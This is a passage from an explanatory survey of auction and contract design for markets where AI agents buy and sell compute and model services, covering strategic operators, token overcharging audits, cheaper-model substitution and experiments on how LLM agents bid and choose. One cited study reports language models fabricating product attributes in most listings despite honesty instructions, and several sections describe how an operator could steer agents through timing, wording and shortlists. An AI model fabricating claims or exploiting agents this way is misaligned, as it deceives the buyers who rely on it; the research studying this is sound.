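The guarantee improves if the market has what Trivedi and colleagues call a competitive floor, which means that several agents usually value a prompt at no less than some share α of the average best value. If at least two agents always do, they bid each other up to the floor. The winner never bids more than its value, so the value created can't fall below the floor either. The guarantee becomes

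(1 − 1/*e*) + α/*e*,

which is about 82% when α is one half.

Real competition is less reliable because some unusual prompts suit only one model. Suppose a given number of agents reach 90% of the average best value on 90% of prompts. With two such agents, the guarantee is no better than the usual 63%, but it rises to 74% with four and 84% with 16.

The guarantee can also improve if the agents' values are nearly independent once everyone has seen the prompt. Values tend to move together because some prompts are hard for every model, but agents can see much of that difficulty from the prompt. As the remaining dependence shrinks, the guarantee approaches 86.5%. In the data that Trivedi and colleagues used, the prompt alone explained an average of 67% of the variation in an agent's value, and adding a rival's value explained only another 5 percentage points. However, they built each value by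 averaging over similar prompts, which can make the prompt look more informative than it is.

The data came from EmbedLLM, which contains scored answers from 112 models to more than 30,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, question answering and reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues used 110 of the models. They set each model's value for a prompt at its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost proportional to its size. They sorted the prompts into 20 groups and gave each simulated bidder the prompt's group, its own value and the general pattern of its rivals' values in that group. A program then adjusted each bidder's shading in response to the other bidders' shading until the bids settled.

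| How the market assigns prompts | Share of best possible value | Share in the method's worst group |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, deliberately bad equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each group | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| One model for every prompt | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Random choice | 54.2% | 8.3% |

The simulated auction did far better than the 79.9% that the competitive-floor formula guaranteed for this market. Part of its lead over the fixed assignments comes from better information, since each bidder knew its own value for the particular prompt. Real agents may judge their chances less accurately.

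Thin markets lose more value. Trivedi and colleagues compared four-model groups with nearly the same best possible value. With four similar chat models, the winner shaded its bid by 12.3%, and a deliberately bad equilibrium lost 0.4% of the value. With one strong general-purpose model and three weak specialists, the winner shaded by 29.1% and the loss was 5.1%. A group with two general-purpose models and two specialists lost only 0.8%. A second credible competitor seems to remove most of the loss, which is encouraging for markets in ordinary inference but less so for markets in rare skills or data.

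All these figures assume that bidders find an equilibrium, which language models may not do. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o bid 82–88% of its value whether winners paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

Trivedi and colleagues also suggest that the platform enter its own model, announce what each prompt is worth to that model, and bid exactly that amount. Rivals then have to bid at least as much to win, which raises the guarantee. But this assumes the platform is honest. Suppose a prompt is worth 0.60 to the platform's model and 0.80 to a rival. By announcing 0.75 instead of 0.60, the platform can make the rival pay 0.15 more. If the prompt is worth only 0.70 to the rival, the rival won't bid 0.75, and the platform's weaker model gets the prompt. The announcement works like a reserve price fixed in advance, so it is less dangerous than a fake bid in a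 second-price auction.

### Chains of auctions

Many tasks need several agents to work in sequence. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), each agent buys an unfinished task, works on it and auctions it to the next agent. The last agent collects the reward. An agent that improves the task can resell it for more, so resale prices pass the reward back to earlier agents.

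The first test used a simulated chain of translations with a final reward of $1. When only one agent could perform each step, every auction format failed. In one second-price version, the platform paid each seller the highest bid but charged the buyer only the second-highest. At one step a lone buyer bid $0.88 and paid nothing, so the platform covered the whole amount. In another version, the seller received only what the buyer paid, which was nothing. Under the first-price rule, lone buyers learned to bid almost nothing, so agents earlier in the chain could no longer cover their costs and the market collapsed.

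Enough competition fixed this. With two agents competing at each step, the first-price chain worked for two of the four methods the agents used to learn bidding. With four agents, it worked for all four methods.

The market did well on more realistic tasks, but its results depended on how the agents learned to bid. In a simulated news market, agents with access to different documents competed to add evidence before another agent wrote the answer. The market succeeded on 73.4% of tasks, compared with 48.4% for a single controller using the same small model. A controller using a much larger model reached 78.8% at about ten times the cost. But when the agents learned to bid by a different method, the market succeeded on only 40.0%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, a market of this kind scored 74.8%, compared with 72.6% for a controller with similar costs.

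Paying its own bid protects an agent only if the agent can work out for itself what to bid. In the news market, a central "assessor", a language model, scored each agent's relevance to the task from 0 to 10, and the agents based their bids on these scores. An operator that ran the assessor could give low scores to its own agents' rivals, and the rivals would bid less and lose without anyone breaking the first-price rule.

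### Splitting the operator's job

Garimidi and colleagues use the first-price rule on blockchains where several producers contribute to each block. Each producer picks transactions up to a limit. The software confirms every transaction that at least one producer picked, charges each user its bid and divides the revenue equally among the producers, regardless of which transactions each one picked.

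The equal split keeps operators from leaving slots idle by picking the same buyer. Suppose two operators control one GPU slot each, and the two highest bids are 7 and 3. If operators shared a buyer's payment only when they had picked the same buyer, both would pick the agent that bid 7. Each would earn 3.50, more than the 3 available from the other agent, and one slot would stay idle. With an equal split of all revenue, serving both agents earns each operator 5.

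Garimidi and colleagues prove that, whatever the users bid, no operator can gain by departing from a plan that maximises the total, because each operator receives a fixed share of it. Any other stable outcome either yields the same winning bids or leaves at least one operator worse off and none better off. If the operators follow the plan, the total value is at least 63.2% of the maximum, even when values are correlated. The same bound applies to a single operator with several slots, provided each job needs only one slot.

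They also show that no deterministic mechanism with this incentive guarantee for operators can be truthful and also ensure a fixed share of the possible value, however small. Prices that depend on other bids give the operator a reason to submit fake bids, and if the mechanism burned all the revenue, the operator would have no reason to serve anyone. That leaves fixed prices, and when every buyer's value is below them, nobody gets served. Even without truthful bidding, no such mechanism can ensure all of the possible value.

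Having several operators could make it harder to shut a buyer out, because one operator can serve a buyer that another ignores. Garimidi and colleagues leave this benefit for later work. The equal split gives all the operators the same interest, so the paper's guarantee doesn't come from competition between them.

The split also gives each operator a reason to make private deals with agents. Suppose an agent would bid 6, which earns each of two operators 3. One operator could instead let the agent in with an official bid of zero and a private payment of 4. The agent saves 2, that operator earns an extra 1, and the other loses 3. An operator running the market alone would have no reason to offer this deal, because it already keeps the whole 6.

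### Deals before the auction and offers after it

Banchio and colleagues showed that private costs can undermine a first-price auction. They point out that the operator can solve this by publicly announcing the reserve price before contacting any buyer. But buyers can't verify that the operator hasn't already spoken to one of them.

In their example, two buyers each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.70. If the cost is 0, the seller should announce a reserve price of 1, and a buyer who values the item at 2 would then bid 1.67. If the cost is 0.70, the seller should announce a reserve price of 2.

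Suppose the cost is 0. Before announcing anything, the seller privately offers the first buyer a deal. If the first buyer agrees to pay 1.48, the seller will announce a reserve of 2, and the first buyer will get the item unless the second buyer pays 2. If the first buyer's value is 2, it gains 0.26 on average, compared with at most 0.25 in the honest auction. The seller averages 1.74 instead of 1.67. The second buyer is worse off because it now has to pay its full value to win.

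This deal raises the seller's revenue by only about 4%. It works because the second buyer believes the high reserve reflects a high cost. A market could block the deal by fixing the reserve in advance or letting an outsider set it. Banchio and colleagues show that an ascending auction also resists such deals, even when the reserve depends on a private cost. The objection is therefore serious mainly for operators that sell their own capacity and choose a new reserve for each auction.

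Sornwanee (2026), in *Very Credible Auction*, raises a more basic problem: a shaded bid reveals the buyer's value. In the example with two agents and values between 0 and 1, an operator that receives a bid of 0.40 can infer a value of 0.80. It can then ignore the bid and offer the slot at a take-it-or-leave-it price of 0.80. The agent has no reason to refuse, since it would otherwise get nothing, so the operator takes the entire gain. Buyers that expect this won't bid in a way that reveals their values, so the original equilibrium no longer holds. Sornwanee proves that with a single buyer, the only outcome left is a fixed price of 0.50, whatever the buyer says. The paper doesn't work out what would replace the first-price auction when there are several buyers.

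The operator can easily be prevented from openly demanding more than a buyer bid. A contract can make the winning bid binding, or an escrow service can release only that amount. An AI agent could also have a spending limit equal to its bid, which would make its refusal to pay more believable, provided the operator can't read or change the agent's instructions.

A disguised offer is harder to stop. The operator could win the slot with a fake bid of 0.41, tell the agent that its bid lost, and resell the slot for 0.79 through a company that seems unrelated. The agent would see nothing inconsistent with an honest auction. Even if the operator had to pay the GPU's owner 0.41, it would make 0.38. To remove this easy profit, the market would have to hide the bids until the auction closes and send the payments to someone other than the operator. The operator would then have to risk its own money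 on a slot before knowing what anyone would pay for it.

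## What happens when the sellers of AI services are strategic too?

In the GPU auction, nobody had to ask what a slot cost to supply. A real seller knows its own costs and has a reason to overstate them, just as a buyer that pays its own bid has a reason to understate its value. When both sides have private information, some worthwhile trades won't happen, even if the operator is honest.

Suppose one agent wants a GPU slot and one seller has a slot to offer. The agent's value and the seller's cost are private, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no trading procedure can always make the trade when the value exceeds the cost, unless it gives up one of the following:

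- Both sides do best by being honest.
- Taking part is voluntary, so neither side expects to lose by it.
- No outside money comes in.

The theorem holds whenever the ranges of values and costs overlap and every point within each range is possible. It requires only that honesty be each side's best strategy on average when the other side is also honest, so a stricter standard can't avoid the result. It also covers haggling and posted prices, because a procedure in which both sides report the truth can reproduce the equilibrium of any other procedure.

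The pricing that made the GPU auction truthful requires a subsidy when sellers are strategic too. The buyer pays the lowest value at which it would still have traded, which is the seller's cost. The seller receives the highest cost at which it would still have traded, which is the buyer's value. If the value is 0.70 and the cost is 0.40, the buyer pays 0.40, the seller receives 0.70, and someone else has to supply the remaining 0.30. The average shortfall is 1/6, the same as the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

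Without a subsidy, the market has to skip some worthwhile trades. In this example, for participants to be honest and join voluntarily, the value must exceed the cost by an average of at least 1/2 across the trades that take place. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average would be only 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest gains raises the average while wasting the least value, and the average reaches 1/2 when the market trades only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4.

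A simple procedure achieves this. The buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks for ⅔*c* + ¼, and a buyer with value *v* offers ⅔*v* + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.30 therefore asks for 0.45, and a buyer with a value of 0.50 offers about 0.42, so they don't trade and forgo a gain of 0.20.

### What the operator's fee adds

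Fewer trades happen when the operator takes its income from them. Myerson and Satterthwaite also analyzed a profit-maximizing broker that both sides must trade through. In the same example, the broker arranges a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2. If the value is 0.90 and the cost is 0.20, the broker charges the buyer 0.70, pays the seller 0.40 and keeps 0.30.

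Smaller fees do less damage. If the operator charges a fixed 0.10 per trade, the average gap between value and cost has to rise by half the fee, to 0.55, so trades happen only when the gap is at least 0.325.

| Rule | Smallest gap at which they trade | Worthwhile trades made | Possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with a subsidy of 1/6 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | 0.25 | 56% | 84% |
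| Best rule with a fee of 0.10 | 0.325 | 46% | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | 0.50 | 25% | 50% |

The share of the possible gain from trade that a profit-maximising broker preserves depends on the distributions of buyers' values and sellers' costs. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024) proves that this share is at least half whenever both distributions are uniform, even over different ranges. For some other distributions, it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

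These losses shrink as more traders join. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several earlier papers that found trade becomes almost fully efficient when there are many buyers and sellers. The theorem therefore matters more for a rare dataset with one owner than for an hour on a common GPU.

The theorem also assumes an honest operator. Lecture notes from Ohio State University state the assumption that the operator can commit to the rules even after learning everyone's information. A strategic broker could lie to both sides undetected, much as the operator with the 10% commission lied about the price of a GPU-hour. If the buyer's value is 0.90 and the seller's cost is 0.20, the broker could charge the buyer 0.89 and pay the seller 0.21, keeping 0.68 instead of 0.30.

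### Paying by the token

A seller of AI services may also be the only one who knows how much it supplied. Sellers usually charge for a language model's output by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this affects a seller's incentives.

When the price per token is fixed, a seller can increase its revenue by reporting more tokens than its model generated, without increasing the cost of generating the text. The buyer sees only the text, which can be divided into tokens in more than one way. For example, the name "Damascus" could be two tokens or four.

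Competition can make this worse. Suppose an honest seller charges $10 per million tokens. A rival could advertise $8 and overstate its token counts by 25%, so buyers would pay the same total while believing they had found a bargain.

Artola Velasco and colleagues measured how much a seller could overcharge even if it had to disclose the probabilities with which its model chose each token, and reported only token counts that those probabilities made plausible. Using the small model Llama-3.2-1B and 600 prompts from a public chatbot-testing site, they found that the seller could overcharge by up to 11.2%. The figure fell to 1.8% and then 0.28% as they restricted the model to its more likely tokens. They set the model's randomness high in these tests, as a user might for creative writing. The results show what a seller could gain, but they are not evidence that any seller overcharges this way.

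The paper's remedy is a different pricing rule. Among rules that price each token and add up the prices, a rule removes the incentive to misreport if and only if the total depends only on which characters appear in the text and how often. If two ways of dividing the same text into tokens had different prices, the seller would report the more expensive one. Any text can be divided into single characters, so a token must cost the same as its characters do separately. If every character has the same price, the only rule left is to charge per character.

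A seller can switch to charging per character without changing its average revenue by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and four characters per token, it would charge $2.50 per million characters. But its profit would then vary with the number of characters per token in the text. If generating a million tokens cost it $8, it would lose money on text that averaged three characters per token, because it would collect only $7.50.

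Paying per character fixes only the problem of miscounting. A seller can still earn more by making the answer longer, and the answer's character count doesn't include reasoning tokens that the buyer never sees.

Auditing is an alternative that keeps pay-per-token pricing. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a trusted auditor that sends prompts to the seller and compares each reported token count with the average count the model would use for that text. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when a count is higher than expected and falls when it is lower. An honest seller's score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. In tests of several kinds of misreporting, the auditor caught the seller within about 70 answers. The auditor needs the model's token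 probabilities, which are available for openly published models, but the owner of a private model may refuse to share them.

### Cheaper models and pay for performance

A seller can also report the correct token count but run a cheaper model than the one the buyer paid for. This saves the seller money, and the buyer can't always see which model is running. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that substitution is hard to detect from the answers alone, and studies contracts that pay for measured performance.

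Suppose a cheap model costs 1 to run and passes the buyer's test half the time, while a better one costs 3 and passes 90% of the time. If the buyer pays a flat 4.50, the seller runs the cheap model and keeps 3.50. If the buyer instead pays 5 for a pass and nothing for a failure, the seller expects to make 1.50 with either model, so it gains nothing by substituting the cheap one. The buyer still pays 4.50 on average for the better model, which is 1.50 more than it costs to run.

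A more accurate test would lower the buyer's bill. If the cheap model passed only 10% of the time, a payment of 3.33 per pass would be enough, and the buyer would pay 3 on average. The better test is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than 1.50 per answer.

Saig and colleagues study buyers who run a cheap check first and pay for a detailed evaluation only after certain results. For example, a software team might run a few tests on a fix before deciding whether to run the full suite. When the two evaluations are independent, the best contract for getting the seller to use its most expensive model is simple and easy to compute. Without such structure, even finding a contract within a fixed factor of the best one is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

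Inspection can also use up the buyer's entire gain. In one example, the better model costs 1 to run and produces an answer worth 2, but the buyer must spend another 1 on inspection to know which model the seller used, so paying for both leaves the buyer with nothing.

In theory, the buyer could bring the average cost of inspection close to zero by inspecting very rarely and promising a very large reward when an inspection goes well. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic, partly because a promise to inspect with a certain probability is hard to enforce. If the operator ran the inspections, sellers would have to trust it to inspect as often as it promised.

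The seller also chooses how much computation to spend. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the seller receives a fixed share of the answer's value and picks both the model and the number of tokens. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens but levels off at the model's ceiling. Each model has an activation threshold, the smallest share at which running it is worthwhile for the seller, and there may be a higher share at which the seller switches to the better model.

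Suppose the cheap model has a ceiling of 60% accuracy and a threshold of 5%, while the better one has a ceiling of 90% and a threshold of 10%. The seller switches to the better model when its share reaches about 41.5%, according to Sreenivas and Larson's formulas. If the buyer offers 22%, the best share for the cheap model, it gets 47% accuracy and keeps value worth 36 percentage points. If it offers 41.5%, it gets 68% accuracy and keeps 40 points, so the more generous contract is better for the buyer too. When the researchers fitted the model to six pairs of open models and let both sides learn by trial and error, the contracts settled close to the predicted ones.

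### A procurement auction in full

Such contracts deal with one seller at a time. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) presents a platform that makes sellers compete on price while it learns how good each one is.

In the paper's opening example, two sellers offer equally good models. One charges $0.06 per token at a cost of $0.01, and the other charges $0.07 at a cost of $0.04. Under fixed prices, the buyer pays $0.06. If the sellers had to compete for the task, the one with the lower cost would not have to charge less than $0.04, because its rival would lose money below that price.

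The platform handles a long run of similar queries, such as coding tasks with automated tests. The buyer sets a minimum quality, and no query can cost more than a known maximum, *c*ₘₐₓ. Each seller first answers one query for *c*ₘₐₓ. After that, every query goes through the same steps:

1. Each seller bids its estimate of the average cost of answering a query.
2. The platform drops any seller whose average score is too low, after allowing a margin for bad luck.
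3. If a remaining seller has answered too few queries, the platform gives it this one and pays it *c*ₘₐₓ. These exploration rounds let the platform learn about quality and the sellers learn their own costs.
4. Otherwise, the platform subtracts a discount from each bid and picks the lowest result. The discount is *c*ₘₐₓ times the seller's margin, so it favours sellers the platform knows less about.
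5. The platform scores the answer between 0 and 1 and updates its estimate of the seller's quality.

The margin for a seller that has answered *m* queries is

β(*m*) = √[ln(2π²*Nm*²/3δ) / 2*m*],

where *N* is the number of sellers and δ is the chance of error that the platform will accept. With four sellers and δ at 5%, the margin is about 28 percentage points after 100 answers and 3.5 points after 10,000.

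Outside the exploration rounds, the winner *i* receives

*c*ₘₐₓβ(*m*ᵢ) + the smallest value of [*b*ⱼ − *c*ₘₐₓβ(*m*ⱼ)] among the other remaining sellers *j*,

up to a limit of *c*ₘₐₓ. Here *b*ⱼ is seller *j*'s bid. Suppose *c*ₘₐₓ is 10, seller A bids 2 with a margin of 0.05, and seller B bids 4 with a margin of 0.10. After the discounts, A stands at 1.50 and B at 3, so A wins and receives 0.50 + 3 = 3.50. Any bid below 3.50 would have won A the same payment. As both margins shrink, the payment approaches B's bid of 4, as in an ordinary second-price auction with the roles of buyer and seller reversed.

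Sellers don't know how strong their rivals are or how many queries are still to come. Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that a seller protects itself best against the worst case by bidding its current cost estimate. The next query could be the last, so the seller should want to win it only if the payment covers the estimated cost.

This is weaker than a dominant strategy, because a less cautious seller might accept a loss now to improve its position later. But even when sellers know how many queries there will be, with high probability such tactics gain them very little per query over a long run. If all sellers bid their estimates, the cheapest qualified one ends up with nearly all the queries, and the average payment approaches the second-lowest cost among qualified sellers.

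The researchers tested this on 70,000 queries with simulated sellers, each running one Llama or Qwen model. They had no data on real costs, so they assumed every seller's listed price was 25% above its cost. The table compares the payments near the end of the run with the winner's listed price, which was the lowest among qualified sellers.

| | GPQA (graduate-level science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
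|---|---|---|
| Sellers, and how many qualified | 4, of which 2 | 9, of which 3 |
| Winner | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Winner's share of queries | 97% | 96% |
| Average payment | 10% below list price | 51% above |
| Payment without exploration rounds | 12% below | 37% above |
| Payment in the long run | 6% below | 71% above |

With a 25% mark-up, the auction eventually costs buyers less than the listed price only if the second-cheapest qualified seller's costs are less than 25% above the winner's. Those costs were 18% higher on the science questions but more than twice as high on the mathematics problems, where the winner could collect far more than it had been charging. In that case, buyers would do better to pay the listed price, as long as the seller still offered it.

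The saving on science questions also shrinks with time. The runner-up answers fewer queries, so it has a wider margin and a larger discount, which temporarily holds down the winner's payment. Learning is also slow. The platform needed about 11,000 queries to exclude one model whose accuracy was only 3.7 points below the required level, and the buyer pays for all the exploration.

### Other designs from 2026

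*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, by Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), proposes an auction in which each seller reports its cost and its chance of giving an acceptable answer. If an acceptable answer is worth 10, a seller that reports a 90% chance and a cost of 2 has a score of 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7. The seller with the highest score wins, and it receives 10 minus the runner-up's score if the evaluator accepts the answer. If the evaluator rejects the answer, the winner pays the runner-up's score. When the runner-up's score is 5, the winner therefore gains 5 for an accepted answer or loses 5 for a rejected one, before costs. A seller that exaggerates its chances risks winning queries on which it expects to lose money.

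*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deals with jobs that have several linked steps. Giving one step to a cheaper model can raise the total cost, because the new seller has to process all the text so far and the original seller may have to process it again. The paper's mechanism therefore assigns all the steps together. For each unit of work, it pays the seller the highest cost the seller could have reported without losing that unit. If a seller reports a cost of 2 per unit and would have kept its three units at any report up to 4, it receives 12.

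In Shen, Yang and colleagues' *LLM eBay* (2026), sellers offer fine-tuned models, and buyers want one whose writing style is close to their own so that it needs less further training. The platform tests each model on hidden prompts and adjusts the seller's payment according to how well the results match the style the seller claimed. A seller still gains by lying if the false claim attracts enough extra buyers. In a test with real models, buyers needed 8.5% fewer training steps (uncertainty range 1% to 16%) than when they relied on sellers' claims alone.

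A platform may have no way to test a seller's claims. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings under competitive pressure. The models invented attributes in 63–80% of the listings, despite instructions to be honest. The proposed remedy lowers a seller's reputation when complaints exceed the level an honest seller would receive by mistake. The models fabricated much less once doing so reduced their sales, provided a reminder to reconsider followed each drop in reputation.

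| Design | What sellers report | What the platform decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rontogiannis and colleagues | Estimated cost | The score for each answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Chance of success and cost | Whether the answer is acceptable |
| Liu and colleagues | Cost per unit of work | Who is eligible and how much work each step takes |
| Shen and colleagues | Style and price | The model's measured style |
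| Yang and colleagues | Product attributes | The penalty for complaints |

### Shading a quality score

All five designs give sellers reasons to be honest, but they assume the platform judges quality or eligibility fairly and computes payments or penalties correctly. Chen and colleagues make part of this assumption explicit by stating that the evaluator is fixed and public before bidding starts. A strategic operator could use its control of the scores to move prices.

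Suppose three sellers compete under the rules of Rontogiannis and colleagues, the buyer requires 80% accuracy, and the operator keeps 10% of each payment:

| Seller | Cost | True accuracy | Accuracy after shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 3 | 82% | 70% |
| C | 6 | 88% | 88% |

With honest scores, A eventually wins almost every query and receives 3 for each, which gives the operator a commission of 0.30. But if the operator marks 12 correct answers as wrong out of every 100 answers B gives, B drops out, C becomes the runner-up, and A's payment rises to 6. This doubles both the buyer's bill and the operator's commission, which rises to 0.60.

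The buyer gets the same answers from the same seller, so it sees no drop in quality. A earns more, so it has no reason to object. As with hidden capacity, a public record of the auction wouldn't expose the trick. The operator has to shade the scores only until the platform drops B. After that, the platform sends B no more queries under normal operation, so B can't improve its average.

The margin for bad luck offers some protection. With three sellers and δ at 5%, the operator would need to grade about 1,000 of B's answers before a score of 70% would exclude B. If the operator lowered B's score only to 79%, which would be much harder to notice, it would need to grade about 150,000 answers.

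A fixed fee per query would remove this particular gain, unless the operator owned one of the sellers. The direction of the shading also depends on who benefits. In the auction of Chen and colleagues, the party that evaluates the answer also pays for it. If the runner-up's score is 5, that party would collect 5 from the winner by rejecting a good answer, instead of paying 5 by accepting it.

Sellers can check a score most easily when it comes from an automated test. If the platform published its tests and B's graded answers, B could rerun the tests and prove that 12 of the marks were wrong. Hidden tests are harder to check, but the platform could commit to them cryptographically before bidding and reveal them afterwards, as buyers do with sealed bids. When another model grades an essay, B could rerun the grading only if the platform disclosed the model and its instructions, and even then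 there would be no correct answer to check the score against.

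## Do AI agents bid and choose as the theorems assume?

The theorems assume that each buyer knows what a slot is worth to it and bids accordingly. A truthful auction doesn't protect an agent that misjudges the slot's value or bids badly. In experiments, the better language models now bid well in simple auctions, but a marketplace can still easily steer their choices between offers.

### Bidding in sealed auctions

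*Engineering Simplicity* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in second-price auctions. Newer models have superseded all four. Each auction had three bidders with random values between $0 and $49. On average, the models bid from $0.50 (Claude) to $5.30 (Gemma) below their values. Their most common written plan was to bid just under the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids.

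Such mistakes can cost the operator money. If the agent that values a GPU slot at 5 bids 4, both winners pay 4 and revenue falls from 10 to 8. The operator of a second-price auction therefore has a reason to help agents bid well.

All four models did better in a simpler format, the ascending auction, where each bidder decides only whether to stay in at the current price. The average shortfall there was between $0.10 and $1.20, and Gemma's fell from $5.30 to $0.30. In the sealed auction, reminding agents that their bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Prompting them to think about what rivals might bid raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93.

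The newer GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of $0.03 with the ordinary instructions. However, a rewording that described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids raised Claude Sonnet 5's error from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, the model mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best bid for that format. Gemini's error rose to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. The operator's wording of the rules can therefore change how even a capable model bids.

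*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares five models' bids with human bids reconstructed from published experiments. The table shows how far bids by people and two of the models deviated from the theoretical bid on average, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
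|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% |

In the common-value auctions, the item was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of its value. The winner tends to be a bidder whose estimate was too high, so a good bidder has to allow for this. GPT-5-mini handled this less reliably than it handled private values. Selling a dataset of uncertain quality may resemble these auctions more than selling a GPU-hour does.

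GPT-5-mini also failed in the ascending auctions. It stated the best strategy at the start but then didn't answer the individual price calls, so Shah and colleagues recorded no bids from it. A format that helps a weak model may cause a strong one to fail unless the agent can submit its exit price instead of answering each call.

Many buyers will use smaller, cheaper models. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) tested six open reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each model saw its own value and a menu of five or seven bids with estimated chances of winning, and had to pick the most profitable bid in an auction where the winner pays what it bid. When the researchers stopped the reasoning at 768 tokens on scenarios built from eBay prices, wrong answers cost the models 7–17% of what an exact calculator would have earned. The models often passed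 over the best bid even after ranking it first in their own calculations, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu.

Five of the models also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They closed 91–100% of the gap between their results without reasoning and the calculator's. For four of them, the extra tokens cost about a cent or less per decision. An operator that hosts buyers' agents could save that money by cutting their reasoning short, and under a first-price rule it might also collect higher bids.

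### Choosing between offers

In many purchases, the agent searches, compares offers and pays without bidding. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study such purchases. Agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. A purchase counted as a success only if it included everything the customer wanted, and the customer's gain was the value of a successful purchase minus the price.

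Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. Newer versions have since replaced all the proprietary models. The agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The paper reports that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest bias it reports was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where the model chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

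An operator that relays offers could exploit agents that accept the first suitable one by controlling when offers arrive. Suppose the operator owns a seller that offers a GPU slot for 6, while a rival offers an identical slot for 4. If the operator delivers the rival's offer two seconds after its own seller's, such an agent pays 6, even though the operator hasn't changed either price.

The agents made worse purchases when they had more businesses to choose from. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. But when the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents' results therefore depended heavily on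 whoever chose the shortlist.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested only the agent's final choice among products. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, each chose from eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, with 500 versions for each of eight product categories.

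All three models preferred the top row, but their column preferences differed. By the study's estimates, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. Low prices, high ratings, many reviews and an "Overall Pick" badge made a product more likely to be chosen, while a "Sponsored" label made it less likely.

The models also sometimes failed to choose a clearly better product. GPT-4.1 didn't choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price gap was small. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose a product with a slightly higher rating 28.7% of the time. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still strongly affected their choices when they received a text list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference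 from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could suddenly lose customers without changing its product or price.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures a marketing cue's influence on AI agents as the price premium the cue can offset. The agents responded to some cues and not others, and they strongly favoured the first option. An operator could use the same method to work out how much to charge sellers for a badge or a top position.

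### Steering with true information

An operator can mislead agents without lying to them. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces where agents had to search, compare and buy through a browser. In each of 52 tasks, exactly one of about 70 products met all the user's requirements and was best on every stated preference. Each marketplace had a neutral version and one that favoured other products through eight common sales practices, including sponsored slots, rankings, badges and late disclosure of charges. All the facts were true, and the agent could find them before paying.

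The tests used GPT-5.6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.5-122B and Grok-4.3. On average, the agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral marketplaces and 17.3% in the slanted ones. GPT-5.6-Sol, a July 2026 model that OpenAI has since superseded, did best at low reasoning effort, but even its rate fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

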